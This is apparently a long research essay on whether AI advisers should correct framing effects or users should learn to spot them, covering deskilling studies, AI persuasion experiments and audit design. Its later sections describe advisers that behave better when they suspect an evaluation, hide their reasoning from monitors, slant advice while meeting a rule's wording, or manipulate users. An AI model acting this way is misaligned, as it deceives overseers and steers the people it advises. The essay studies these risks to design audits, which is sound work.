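| General warning | AI systems can persuade and can be selective | Before the conversation | Anyone, such as a website or a regulator | Very little, since the warning applies to AI systems in general |
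| LLMimic | How developers train models, and how bias and persuasion get into their answers | Before the conversation | A teacher or a program | It must understand how models work and keep the lesson up to date |
| AI Watchdog | Which technique a message seems to use | During the conversation | A separate AI system | It must recognize the technique from the text alone and have no stake in the user's choice |
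| DISARM | Which tactic a reply uses and what aim it may serve | During the conversation | A system that reads the adviser's plan | It must have access to the plan, and the plan must be honest |

Methods that tell the user more about a particular message depend more on whoever provides the information. A general warning would be equally true whoever wrote it. DISARM's tags were accurate because the researchers had built the chatbot to reveal its tactics, and a company that wanted to manipulate its customers would have no reason to do the same. A regulator might require developers to provide access to an adviser's planned tactics, but it would then need some way to check that the adviser followed the plan it wrote.

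Live alerts fall between training users to notice framing themselves and requiring advisers to correct it. With an alert, the adviser goes on as before, a second adviser notices the framing and alerts the user, and the user decides what to do. This leaves the user with more of the decision than a corrected message would. But the user also depends on the second adviser to keep watching, much as the patient whose doctor always gave both rates depended on that doctor.

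The second adviser uses frames too. A tag that reads "emotional pressure" encourages people to see a reply as an attack when they might otherwise see ordinary sympathy. A wrong tag can do harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment on monitoring systems in which mistaken warnings steered people away from accurate information. They designed AI Watchdog to display a suspected technique and a question instead of a verdict, which should limit the damage. They also chose a model that could eventually run on the user's own computer, so that the monitor would not have to belong to the chatbot's company.

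For equivalence frames, a monitor could do better than an alert. When it finds a survival rate without a death rate, it could add the missing number, which takes only subtraction and no knowledge of the adviser's motives. Emphasis frames are harder, because a monitor that reads only the conversation cannot compare an option with one that was never mentioned. AI Watchdog could catch the chatbot favoring one hotel because the chatbot had described both. If the chatbot had recommended the "boutique gem" and never mentioned the cheaper hotel nearby, the text would have contained no imbalance to detect.

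## Does having frames corrected weaken the ability to notice them?

Having frames corrected could weaken people's ability to notice them, but nobody appears to have tested this. In other fields, people who let an AI system do a task for them tend to learn less than people who do it themselves or ask for explanations. The evidence that AI help erodes a skill people already have is weaker. An adviser might reduce both risks by asking users to describe a choice in a different way before it shows them its own alternative.

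A patient whose adviser always gives the death rate alongside the survival rate gets no practice in working it out herself. Her choices may be as consistent as those of someone who can, so everyone, including her, may conclude that she doesn't need to practice.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes the same difficulty with programmers. Some use AI to practice better and others use it to avoid practicing, but both can produce the same AI-assisted work. The study covers 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce any restriction on AI, and tracks a pattern in their practice records that the researchers link to AI. A stronger pattern was associated with slower improvement among users who were not on the rosters of two elite contests, but not among those who were. One explanation is that contests that ban AI screen out people who have let it replace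 practice.

People may not have much of this skill to lose, since most don't look for a second frame unprompted. The more likely harm is that people who might have learned to look never do. They will still be able to subtract 90 from 100, but they may never get into the habit of doing it when they are given only the 90.

### Nudges, boosts and what remains

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish nudges, which steer behavior by changing the setting of a choice, from boosts, which build a person's competence to choose. An employer who enrolls everyone in a pension plan unless they opt out is nudging. The policy works because people tend to do nothing, but it doesn't teach them about saving. Trainers gave small-business owners a boost by teaching them to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to write an IOU whenever they moved cash between the two. The owners could then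 count the business drawer at the end of the month to see their profit. This rule of thumb improved their financial practices more than standard accounting lessons did.

Framing can be a nudge, since Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff include the wording of equivalent statements among the features that nudges adjust. A surgeon who says "90 survive" to steer a patient toward surgery is nudging her. An adviser who gives both the survival and death rates is closer to providing what Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call a short-term boost, which improves a decision only in the context where someone provides it. A long-term boost gives people a skill they can use elsewhere.

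Research on probabilities illustrates the difference between a short-term boost and a lasting one. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects it in 80% of them but also gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Counts make it easier than these percentages do to see how likely someone with a positive result is to be ill. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 8 of those test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy people, so only 8 of the 107 people with positive results are ill. A doctor who supplies the counts gives the patient a short-term boost. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001) used a computer tutorial to teach people to convert probabilities into counts themselves, and 15 weeks later their performance had not dropped.

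That is encouraging for equivalence frames, because a patient who hears a survival rate also has to convert a figure into another form. But the people who took the tutorial presumably recognized that the later test called for what they had learned, while a patient hearing a survival rate from a surgeon has no such cue.

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff offer a practical test for telling nudges from boosts. If behavior reverts when an intervention is removed, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the improvement persists, it was more likely a boost. They add that a nudge repeated for long enough can create a lasting routine and so become a boost by accident.

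To apply this test to framing, an experimenter would take away the adviser and measure the framing gap again. If the gap returned to its original size, that would show that users had depended on the adviser, but not that the adviser had harmed them. To test whether they had lost skill, the experimenter would also need a comparison group whose frames nobody corrected, because the worry is that users would end up worse than if they had never had an adviser.

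#### Trials that compared the two

Boosts have not clearly outlasted nudges when researchers have tested them side by side. *Defaults at Work* describes an office experiment that compared coaching with nudges that set adjustable desks to standing height once a day. Coaching had no effect. One week after the nudges ended, the time people spent standing had fallen by 34% to 51%, depending on the version of the nudge, but was still above its starting level.

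*A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation* describes a trial in student housing. Students in the boost group scanned a code to receive weekly tips on saving energy, while those in the nudge group could visit a dashboard with normative feedback. The researchers expected the boost to save more energy over time. It did so for 11 weeks, but then its effect weakened, as the nudge's did. By the end of May, the boost group was scanning less than one tip a week. A lesson can build competence only while people keep paying attention to it, so any training in framing that depends on regular practice faces the same problem.

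Caballero and Ploner (2022) gave people either nudge-like or boost-like help with managing a budget of resources, then had them repeat the task a week later without help. Which kind of help was better depended on household income. This suggests no single remedy will suit every user of an AI adviser.

Even a lasting improvement does not prove that anyone has learned anything. In *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues examined 38 field experiments with a nudge that reduces home energy use. Half of the savings remained after the original residents moved out, which ended the nudge. The researchers attribute this to technology that those residents had adopted. A patient could likewise stay consistent without her adviser because her hospital has redesigned its forms, or because she still has an app that converts survival rates. A test of her skill would have to remove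 these aids too.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centers. According to Scimex, each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI.

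The six-point drop is unlikely to be chance, but AI may not have caused it. The study was not randomized, and the patients or the season could have affected detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier. Detection in the procedures that used AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. That difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if something other than the absence of AI was lowering detection.

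A larger study in Norway found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
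|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but almost none of the improvement remained after the AI was removed, once the results were adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' performance barely changed, though the study included too few procedures to rule out a drop of up to about five points. It also had no doctors who worked without AI throughout, so ordinary learning over two years could have hidden some loss of skill.

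Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors who expect the system to mark a growth may search less carefully, then recover when they know they are working without it. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI detection. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after a hospital introduced AI, so even a temporary drop is not inevitable.

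Looking for a polyp is like looking for a missing frame in that nobody announces there is something to find. If expectation is the cause, a patient used to automatic correction might be most vulnerable in the week she switches to a surgeon who doesn't provide it. But these doctors had practiced their skill thousands of times, and most patients have never practiced noticing frames. The doctors were also looking for something visible on the screen, whereas a patient has to notice that the surgeon left out a death rate.

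### People learning with AI

Experiments on learning more closely match the situation of most people who receive advice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library none of them had used. A random half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, as Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports, and the assistant did not save a significant amount of time.

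The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. Someone who never sees an uncorrected frame would similarly miss out on practice in noticing frames.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use in screen recordings. Twelve people relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and their three patterns each had an average quiz score below 40%. Another twelve asked it about concepts or had it explain the code, and their three patterns averaged 65% or more. But people chose their own approach, so the second group may have been more motivated, and one of the patterns included only two people. The quiz, taken immediately after the tasks, shows that some people learned less with AI but doesn't show that anyone lost a skill.

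Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a skill that people already had. They asked people recruited online to solve fraction problems, gave some of them an AI assistant, and removed it without warning before the last three problems. In their first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of those last problems, compared with 74% for the group without AI. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying answers.

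They fixed this in a second experiment with 585 people by giving everyone a test beforehand. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the group without AI solved 77%, a smaller but still significant difference. The AI group also skipped slightly more problems, but that could easily be chance. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%, whereas those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. These two kinds of users had scored similarly beforehand, which makes it somewhat less likely that the difference arose because weaker people chose to ask for answers.

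People are very unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in 10 to 15 minutes. The loss may have occurred because they were annoyed at losing the assistant or less warmed up. The willingness to keep trying may matter more for framing than the arithmetic does. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone later, so it is unclear how long the effect lasts.

People may learn more when help is harder to get, and an adviser that corrects every frame unasked makes help as easy to get as possible. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which the researchers randomly varied how much it cost to ask an AI system for help. Scores later rose by 1.95 among people without AI, 1.66 when help was expensive and 1.32 when it was cheap. This trend is consistent with easy help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak because even the largest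 difference between groups was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

#### A month of judging the news

The closest experiment concerns fake news rather than framing. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points.

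The benefit did not carry over to new items. By the fourth week, people's accuracy on these right after talking to the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Almost all of the decline came from people accepting fake items as real. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance. As in the colonoscopy studies, people may do worst when help has just been available and then mostly recover.

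Without a group that never used the chatbot, Rani and colleagues can't rule out boredom, fatigue or harder items in later weeks as causes. It is clearer that a month of being corrected did not make people noticeably better at judging the news themselves. That matters for rules requiring advisers to correct framing, because the chatbot did roughly what such rules would require when it supplied the missing information and left people with the right answer.

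### Does it matter if the skill fades?

People rely on tools or other people for many skills without coming to harm. Someone who uses a calculator may get worse at long division, but can spend the time deciding what to calculate. Likewise, a patient whose adviser always gives the death rate along with the survival rate can concentrate on how much the first year after treatment matters to her compared with the fifth. If every adviser gave both rates, it would hardly matter that she had never learned to ask for the missing one.

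But an adviser differs from a calculator in two ways. Someone whose calculator breaks knows they have no answer, while a patient who hears only that 90 people survive has an answer that looks complete. A clinic that sells surgery could also profit by leaving out the death rate, whereas nobody profits when a calculator gets a sum wrong. Delegation is therefore safest where a rule covers every adviser and someone checks that they follow it. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff doubt that health care can achieve this, because no government fully controls how drug companies, doctors and patient groups present statistics. They want people to have skills they can use where no rule applies.

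Correction might also teach by example. A patient who has heard "90 survive and 10 die" at every appointment for years may find it odd when a surgeon stops after the first number. This would be one of the accidental boosts that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe. The fake-news experiment is some evidence against this kind of learning, but the chatbot's corrections relied on different facts for each story. The correction for a survival rate always has the same form, so people should find it easier to pick up. With emphasis frames, the missing consideration changes with each topic, so examples would probably teach less.

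AI help can leave people knowing more. Contractor and Reyes found in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) that students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test taken without it. A study session without AI raised scores by about one standard deviation, and AI added roughly another quarter of a standard deviation. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Some of the immediate gain may be unreliable, because students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test.

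*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this result with those of Shen and Tamkin and of Liu and colleagues. The main findings conflict, but the same pattern appears in all three studies. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, the gains were concentrated among students who had AI explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. None of the three studies assigned people to a way of using AI, so the pattern could reflect differences between the people who chose each way. Still, it suggests that what an adviser leaves for the user to do may matter more than whether it helps at all.

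### Advisers that ask questions

Some philosophers have proposed AI systems that leave most of the thinking to the user. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) argue for an assistant that helps people improve their moral judgment through conversation. An interviewee in Nautilus contrasts it with systems that learn a user's values and then recommend an action, which don't improve the user's ability to decide. Lara (2021) goes further in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, arguing that AI would be better than human teaching at making people more moral only if it aimed to increase their ability to decide reflectively instead of influencing their behavior directly.

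The proposal suits emphasis frames well. An adviser can't look up the correct list of considerations about an oil pipeline, but it can ask a supporter what someone living on the route would say. The proposal is less suitable when a treatment is described by its survival rate, because a patient who fails to answer the adviser's question still needs to know how many people die.

There is only limited evidence that asking guiding questions works better than giving answers. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practiced math with GPT-4 did worse later without it, and a version designed to guide their learning partly prevented this. In the fake-news experiment, people whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to be more accurate before using it in each session (a correlation of 0.46), while those whose chatbot gave away the answer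 at the start tended to be less accurate (−0.31). But Rani and colleagues examined many such strategies after the fact, and the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task. Guiding questions were also associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversations, though this could be chance. If both patterns are real, an adviser that only asks questions would protect people somewhat less during the conversation but help them become more skilled later.

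#### Asking first, then correcting

An adviser could avoid that trade by doing both. Suppose a patient writes that her surgeon says 90 of 100 people survive the operation, and asks whether she should have it. The adviser could proceed in four steps:

1. Before she states a preference, it asks her to describe the same figure in another way.
2. She writes an answer, such as "10 people die", or skips the question.
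3. It shows her its own second frame whatever she wrote, and points out anything she missed or misunderstood.
4. It asks what else she would want to know before choosing, then adds important omissions, such as the usual survival rate or the results for radiation.

The order matters because people tend to stick with their first answer, as the Princeton students did. Asking for a description is also better than asking for reasons, because a patient can give reasons while still thinking within the surgeon's frame. The adviser would learn from her answer what she has understood. It would have discovered at the second step that the students in Milan were adding up overlapping death rates, which it would not have learned by only printing both sets of figures.

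Answering the question takes effort, so many users would skip it, and those who skipped it most would probably be the ones who needed the practice. Making people type replies to AI Watchdog's alerts brought no clear benefit. An adviser could ask only occasionally, and less often once a user regularly produced the second frame. In an emergency, it should give the figures without asking.

### A test without the adviser

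An experimenter could test whether correction weakens the ability to notice frames by randomly assigning people to an adviser that leaves frames alone, one that corrects them automatically, or one that asks first and then corrects. After several months, the experimenter would remove the adviser and give everyone new choices, each in only one wording, that seem to come from an unrelated source. The experimenter should test some people the next day and others a few months later, because the colonoscopy and fake-news results suggest that a drop in performance right after losing help may be temporary.

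If automatic correction weakens people's ability to notice frames, those who received it should show a larger framing gap than those who did not. Equal gaps would mean that relying on the adviser had not weakened this ability. A smaller gap in the corrected group would mean that people had learned to notice frames by seeing them corrected.

The framing gap is an insensitive measure of people's ability to notice frames. If the gap were 40 points among people who had never had corrections, the experiment would need about 2,500 people in total, answering one question each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 50 points among those who had. The experiment could measure the ability more directly by letting people ask the new source one question before choosing and counting how many ask for the missing figure. About 600 people would be enough to detect a fall from 30% to 20%. This would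 also distinguish people who look for the second frame from those who are consistent for another reason, such as always choosing the safer option.

The adviser that asks first would have to pass two tests. Months after they stop using it, its users should ask for the missing figure more often than those who had automatic correction, and show a smaller framing gap. Their choices while they still had the adviser should also have been at least as consistent as the other group's, since otherwise they would have made worse decisions while learning the skill.

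## What happens to each approach when the adviser is more capable than its user?

Both approaches get weaker as the adviser gets more capable. Training fails when frames become too subtle for users to notice. A rule requiring advisers to correct framing doesn't depend on users noticing it, but the rule fails when nobody can tell whether the adviser obeys it, and then it fails for all of that adviser's users at once. Outsiders can check a rule about equivalence frames without being as capable as the adviser, but they have no comparable check for emphasis frames.

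### How training and rules fail

A patient with some practice can notice the framing when a surgeon says only that 90 of 100 people survive, because she can subtract to find the missing figure. A more capable adviser could influence her less conspicuously, without saying any single sentence she would object to. Over half an hour, it might ask about her grandchildren just before mentioning the five-year results, describe a patient who recovered after surgery and one who relapsed after radiation, and answer every question truthfully. Better teaching may not help, because teachers can only explain frames they recognize themselves. Even two of the researchers who built DISARM's manipulative chatbot agreed only moderately on its tactics.

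Under a rule, the patient doesn't have to recognize framing as long as the adviser complies. But an adviser can give both survival and death rates, as the rule requires, and still favor surgery in everything else it writes. It can also stop complying without anyone intending it. Suppose a company trains its chatbot on users' ratings, which are slightly higher for replies that don't mention death. The chatbot could gradually stop giving death rates, and each reply would still look complete.

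Training fails less uniformly than a rule requiring advisers to correct framing. If the rule fails, it fails in every conversation the adviser has, possibly with millions of people. With training, some users may notice a frame that others miss, and anyone who notices can warn the others. If ten users each have an independent one-in-two chance of noticing a frame, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. But training loses this advantage as frames get subtler. If each user has only a one-in-five chance of noticing, all ten will miss about one frame in nine.

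### Does persuasiveness grow with capability?

Larger models tend to be more persuasive, but how developers train and prompt a model can matter more than its size. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models that were trying to change their minds. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with an additional opinion shift of 1.6 points on a 100-point scale. The shifts produced by two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

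Researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then sent people the reply it ranked highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with that of a much larger model, a version of GPT-4o. An adviser can therefore become much better at persuasion without becoming more capable in general, and a regulator who watched only the largest models would miss the improvement.

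Instructing models to provide facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The instruction to provide facts also made some models less accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did, even though the debaters included four world champions and were paid to research the issues in advance. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved by only one point, which could be chance. This is indirect evidence about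 user-side training, because the debaters were learning to persuade, not to resist persuasion. But it shows that even experts may gain little from a day's practice with a more capable system.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages worked better. When the researchers restricted it to messages of about 55 words, sent after about a minute and a half, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. This suggests an unusual rule for advisers, because anyone can check compliance by counting words and seconds, without knowing what the adviser left out. But a strict limit would keep a patient from getting a full answer about her treatment, and an adviser could still choose its 12 claims to favor surgery.

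The number of claims a chatbot makes may not always explain how persuasive it is. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Instructing the models to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Conversations with more sources and numbers were not noticeably more persuasive, but conversations that urged people to act were more persuasive. These last two results are correlations, and a chatbot may urge action mainly when someone already seems receptive.

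A model's general ability is also an imperfect predictor of how persuasive it is. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were much more persuasive. Yet Grok 4, which had scored about twice as high as an earlier leading model on a difficult expert exam, was generally the least persuasive model that Chen and colleagues tested. More capable models are probably more persuasive on average, but persuasiveness varies widely among the most capable ones.

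#### What these experiments mean for advice

People can change their minds without losing independent judgment. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. The distinction is sound, but inspecting reasons takes time. Conversations in the 2026 experiments typically lasted about 14 minutes, so someone facing 37 claims would have had to assess more than two a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied or made things up. People who can't spot false claims are unlikely to do better at spotting true claims that leave something out.

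People may also be less resistant to an AI system than to a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was AI argued less and were more persuaded. They apparently saw little point in arguing with something whose position they thought was fixed. A useful lesson might therefore teach people to argue with an AI adviser to test their own view, whether or not they can change the adviser's.

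An AI that persuades people in an experiment may not influence them elsewhere. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behavior most. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability is still between that of an average person and an average professional. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns had superhuman persuasion technology, its effects should be visible by now, and they are not.

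This skepticism applies less to advice than to campaigning. A campaign has to get voters to spend 14 minutes with a chatbot, whereas a patient who wants advice starts the conversation herself. The effect of one conversation also mostly fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. But a patient may agree to surgery the same week, and someone who consults an adviser every day will be exposed to its emphasis again before the previous effect wears off.

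### A worked example

Suppose an adviser corrects a share *c* of the frames a user would otherwise meet, and the user notices a share *d* of the rest. The share neither corrected nor noticed is (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*). The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | *c* | *d* | Frames that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule works and users are in practice | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5% |
| The rule works but users are out of practice | 0.9 | 0.2 | 8% |
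| The rule fails unnoticed and users are in practice | 0.4 | 0.5 | 30% |
| The rule fails unnoticed and users are out of practice | 0.4 | 0.2 | 48% |

Users' lack of practice lets through only three more frames in every hundred while the rule works, but 18 more after it fails. A company that measured users' decisions only while its adviser was working well would conclude that their skills made little difference, which would be true only until the rule failed.

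The two failures are also unlikely to be independent, partly because greater capability can cause both. An adviser that can write frames too subtle for users to notice may also be able to satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. A developer who trains a model to persuade people could cause both failures without intending either.

Another reason is that the frames an adviser fails to correct are probably hard to notice. Imagine 100 frames, of which 60 are obvious and 40 subtle. Users notice 70% of the obvious frames and 20% of the subtle ones, or half of them overall. If the adviser corrects all the obvious frames and 30 of the subtle ones, the ten that remain are all subtle. Users will notice two of these and miss eight, rather than the five they would miss if they noticed half. A test of how well users notice frames overall would therefore overestimate how well they catch the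 ones the adviser misses.

Disuse could also connect the failures. Users whose adviser corrects nearly everything may get too little practice at noticing frames, although nobody has tested this for framing. Users who notice less will complain less. In the example, users who have kept in practice notice 5 frames in every hundred while the rule works and 30 after it fails, an increase that might alert a regulator. Users whose skill has fallen to 0.2 notice only 12 after the rule fails, so the adviser could break it for longer.

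### The case for not relying on users

Users make a poor second defense, as some philosophers would expect. In 2013 Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij argued that people cannot rely on themselves to become better at forming true beliefs. Overconfidence is central to the problem, because people who overestimate their own judgment see little reason to correct it, even if they know how. They may accept that bias is common and still assume that it mostly affects others. The risk analysts fit this description, since they thought themselves less biased than average both before and after their training.

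If he is right, people sometimes have to improve the conditions in which someone else thinks without waiting to be asked. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism. Courts practice it when they keep a defendant's past crimes from jurors because jurors might give them too much weight. Withholding the evidence, unlike warning jurors about their bias, doesn't rely on them to correct for it. Requiring an AI adviser to state both survival and mortality rates is a mild version, since it adds information without removing any.

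Trying harder to think well can backfire. Ahlstrom-Vij, in *Esoteric Reliabilism*, cites evidence that a commitment to forming beliefs reliably makes people overconfident and leads them to second-guess rules of thumb that work. Someone trained to distrust frames might likewise ignore a surgeon's wording when it contains a useful hint. He proposes keeping the commitment to reliability "esoteric", which suggests that most people would do better without it. For AI advice, this would mean that experts set the standard for correcting frames and users simply benefit from it.

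#### Swapping one influence for another

The main objection is that a patient who can't judge her adviser has only swapped the influence of the surgeon's wording for that of the adviser's selection of facts. She may be better off, just as a juror may reach a better verdict without hearing about a defendant's past crimes. But trial rules are public, lawyers on both sides can object to a judge's decisions, and another court can review them. A patient whose chatbot leaves out the results for radiation without telling her has none of these protections.

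The people who write the rule, train the model and decide that it is working may also overestimate their own judgment, and a company may profit from a generous assessment. The argument against relying on users therefore supports outside checks on everyone, including the experts. It doesn't show that a capable adviser deserves trust, because capability makes an adviser better at whatever its training has led it to do, which may not be what its users need.

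Still, the patient can have some control without judging each frame. Airline passengers who can't assess a pilot's landing technique can still know that pilots have to pass tests set by people who don't work for the airline. The patient could rely on an adviser for similar reasons if someone independent checked it, published the results and gave her a way to switch. She still wouldn't make the same choice without the adviser, so she would lack one mark of independent judgment. But her trust would depend on evidence about the adviser, not just on how convincing it sounds.

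### Checking an adviser without matching it

An auditor can test whether framing affects an adviser's recommendations without knowing which treatment is better. The auditor asks the same question twice, once in terms of survival and once in terms of mortality, and checks whether the recommendation changes. This method works even if the adviser knows far more medicine than the auditor.

Checking whether the adviser supplies the missing figure also takes little work. If *c* has fallen from 0.9 to 0.4, an auditor who reads 30 randomly chosen conversations that contain a one-sided rate will find about 12 corrections instead of the expected 27, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

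But giving both figures may not protect users if the rest of the reply is slanted, so a better audit would measure what people decide. A hospital could randomly give half of its patients a leaflet with survival rates and the other half a leaflet with mortality rates, then let them all consult the adviser. If the adviser corrects the leaflet's frame, about the same share of each group should choose surgery. If choices are split nearly evenly, the audit would need about 800 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the groups, and about 3,100 for a 5-point gap. A widely used adviser would have that many users in a day. Both leaflets are accurate, but patients should be able to decline to take part, and everyone should see both rates before making a final decision.

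This audit would miss an adviser that steered every patient toward surgery, whichever leaflet they had read, because there would be no gap between the leaflet groups. The hospital could add a third group that gets a clear table of both rates and no adviser. If 80% of advised patients chose surgery and only 50% of the table group did, the adviser would be doing more than correcting a frame. It might be explaining the five-year results well or manipulating people. An auditor would need medical knowledge to tell which, and even that might not be enough if the adviser were sufficiently capable.

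#### Why emphasis frames escape

Emphasis frames give people different information, so there are no equivalent descriptions to compare. If half of an adviser's users hear mainly about the jobs a pipeline would create and the other half mainly about the land it would cross, the two groups have learned different things and may reasonably reach different conclusions. A gap between their conclusions shows that emphasis matters, but not which group, if either, heard a fair account.

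The adviser's greater capability matters most when the adviser leaves something out, because a person who knows less can't list considerations that only the adviser has thought of. An auditor could catch some omissions by asking a competing AI system what the adviser left out. But systems trained on similar text may leave out the same things, and someone would still have to decide which omissions matter.

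#### Advisers that suspect a test

Audits are less informative if an adviser behaves differently when it suspects a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

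Suppose an adviser corrects 90% of frames when it suspects a test and 40% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of an auditor's conversations and never with ordinary users, the auditor will measure a correction rate of 88%. The rule will seem to work almost as well as before, while the adviser corrects only 40% of frames for users. Only the 96% comes from a real test, which was not about framing. Ordinary medical questions might arouse less suspicion, although asking the same question in two opposite wordings would be fairly conspicuous.

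An adviser can also suspect a test without changing its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses automated audits in which Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. No evidence shows that any current adviser corrects more frames when it suspects an audit, but auditors can't assume that none do.

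A model's written reasoning may not show auditors why it framed its advice a certain way, because models increasingly don't need to write their reasoning down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems without writing out any steps, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best model could do this only with problems that would take about 6 minutes. Choosing which treatment to describe first takes much less thought than solving these problems. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings, because a deceptive model that recognized a test could appear harmless until its release.

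The hospital audit is less vulnerable than an auditor's questions because it uses real patients making real decisions, so the adviser has no artificial conversation to recognize. Regulators could also compare their test conversations with a random sample of real ones, with names removed. If the adviser corrected 88% of frames in the tests and 40% in the sample, regulators could tell that it behaves differently when tested, even without knowing how the model works.

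### Deliberating about humanity's future

The hardest case for both remedies may be moral deliberation about what humanity should do in the long run. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who imagines in his book *The Precipice* a time when humanity has made itself safe from extinction and can "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". Ord calls this the Long Reflection. People would try to work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices, such as how to settle other star systems. The philosopher William MacAskill has also promoted the idea, and some early descriptions allowed for tens of thousands of years.

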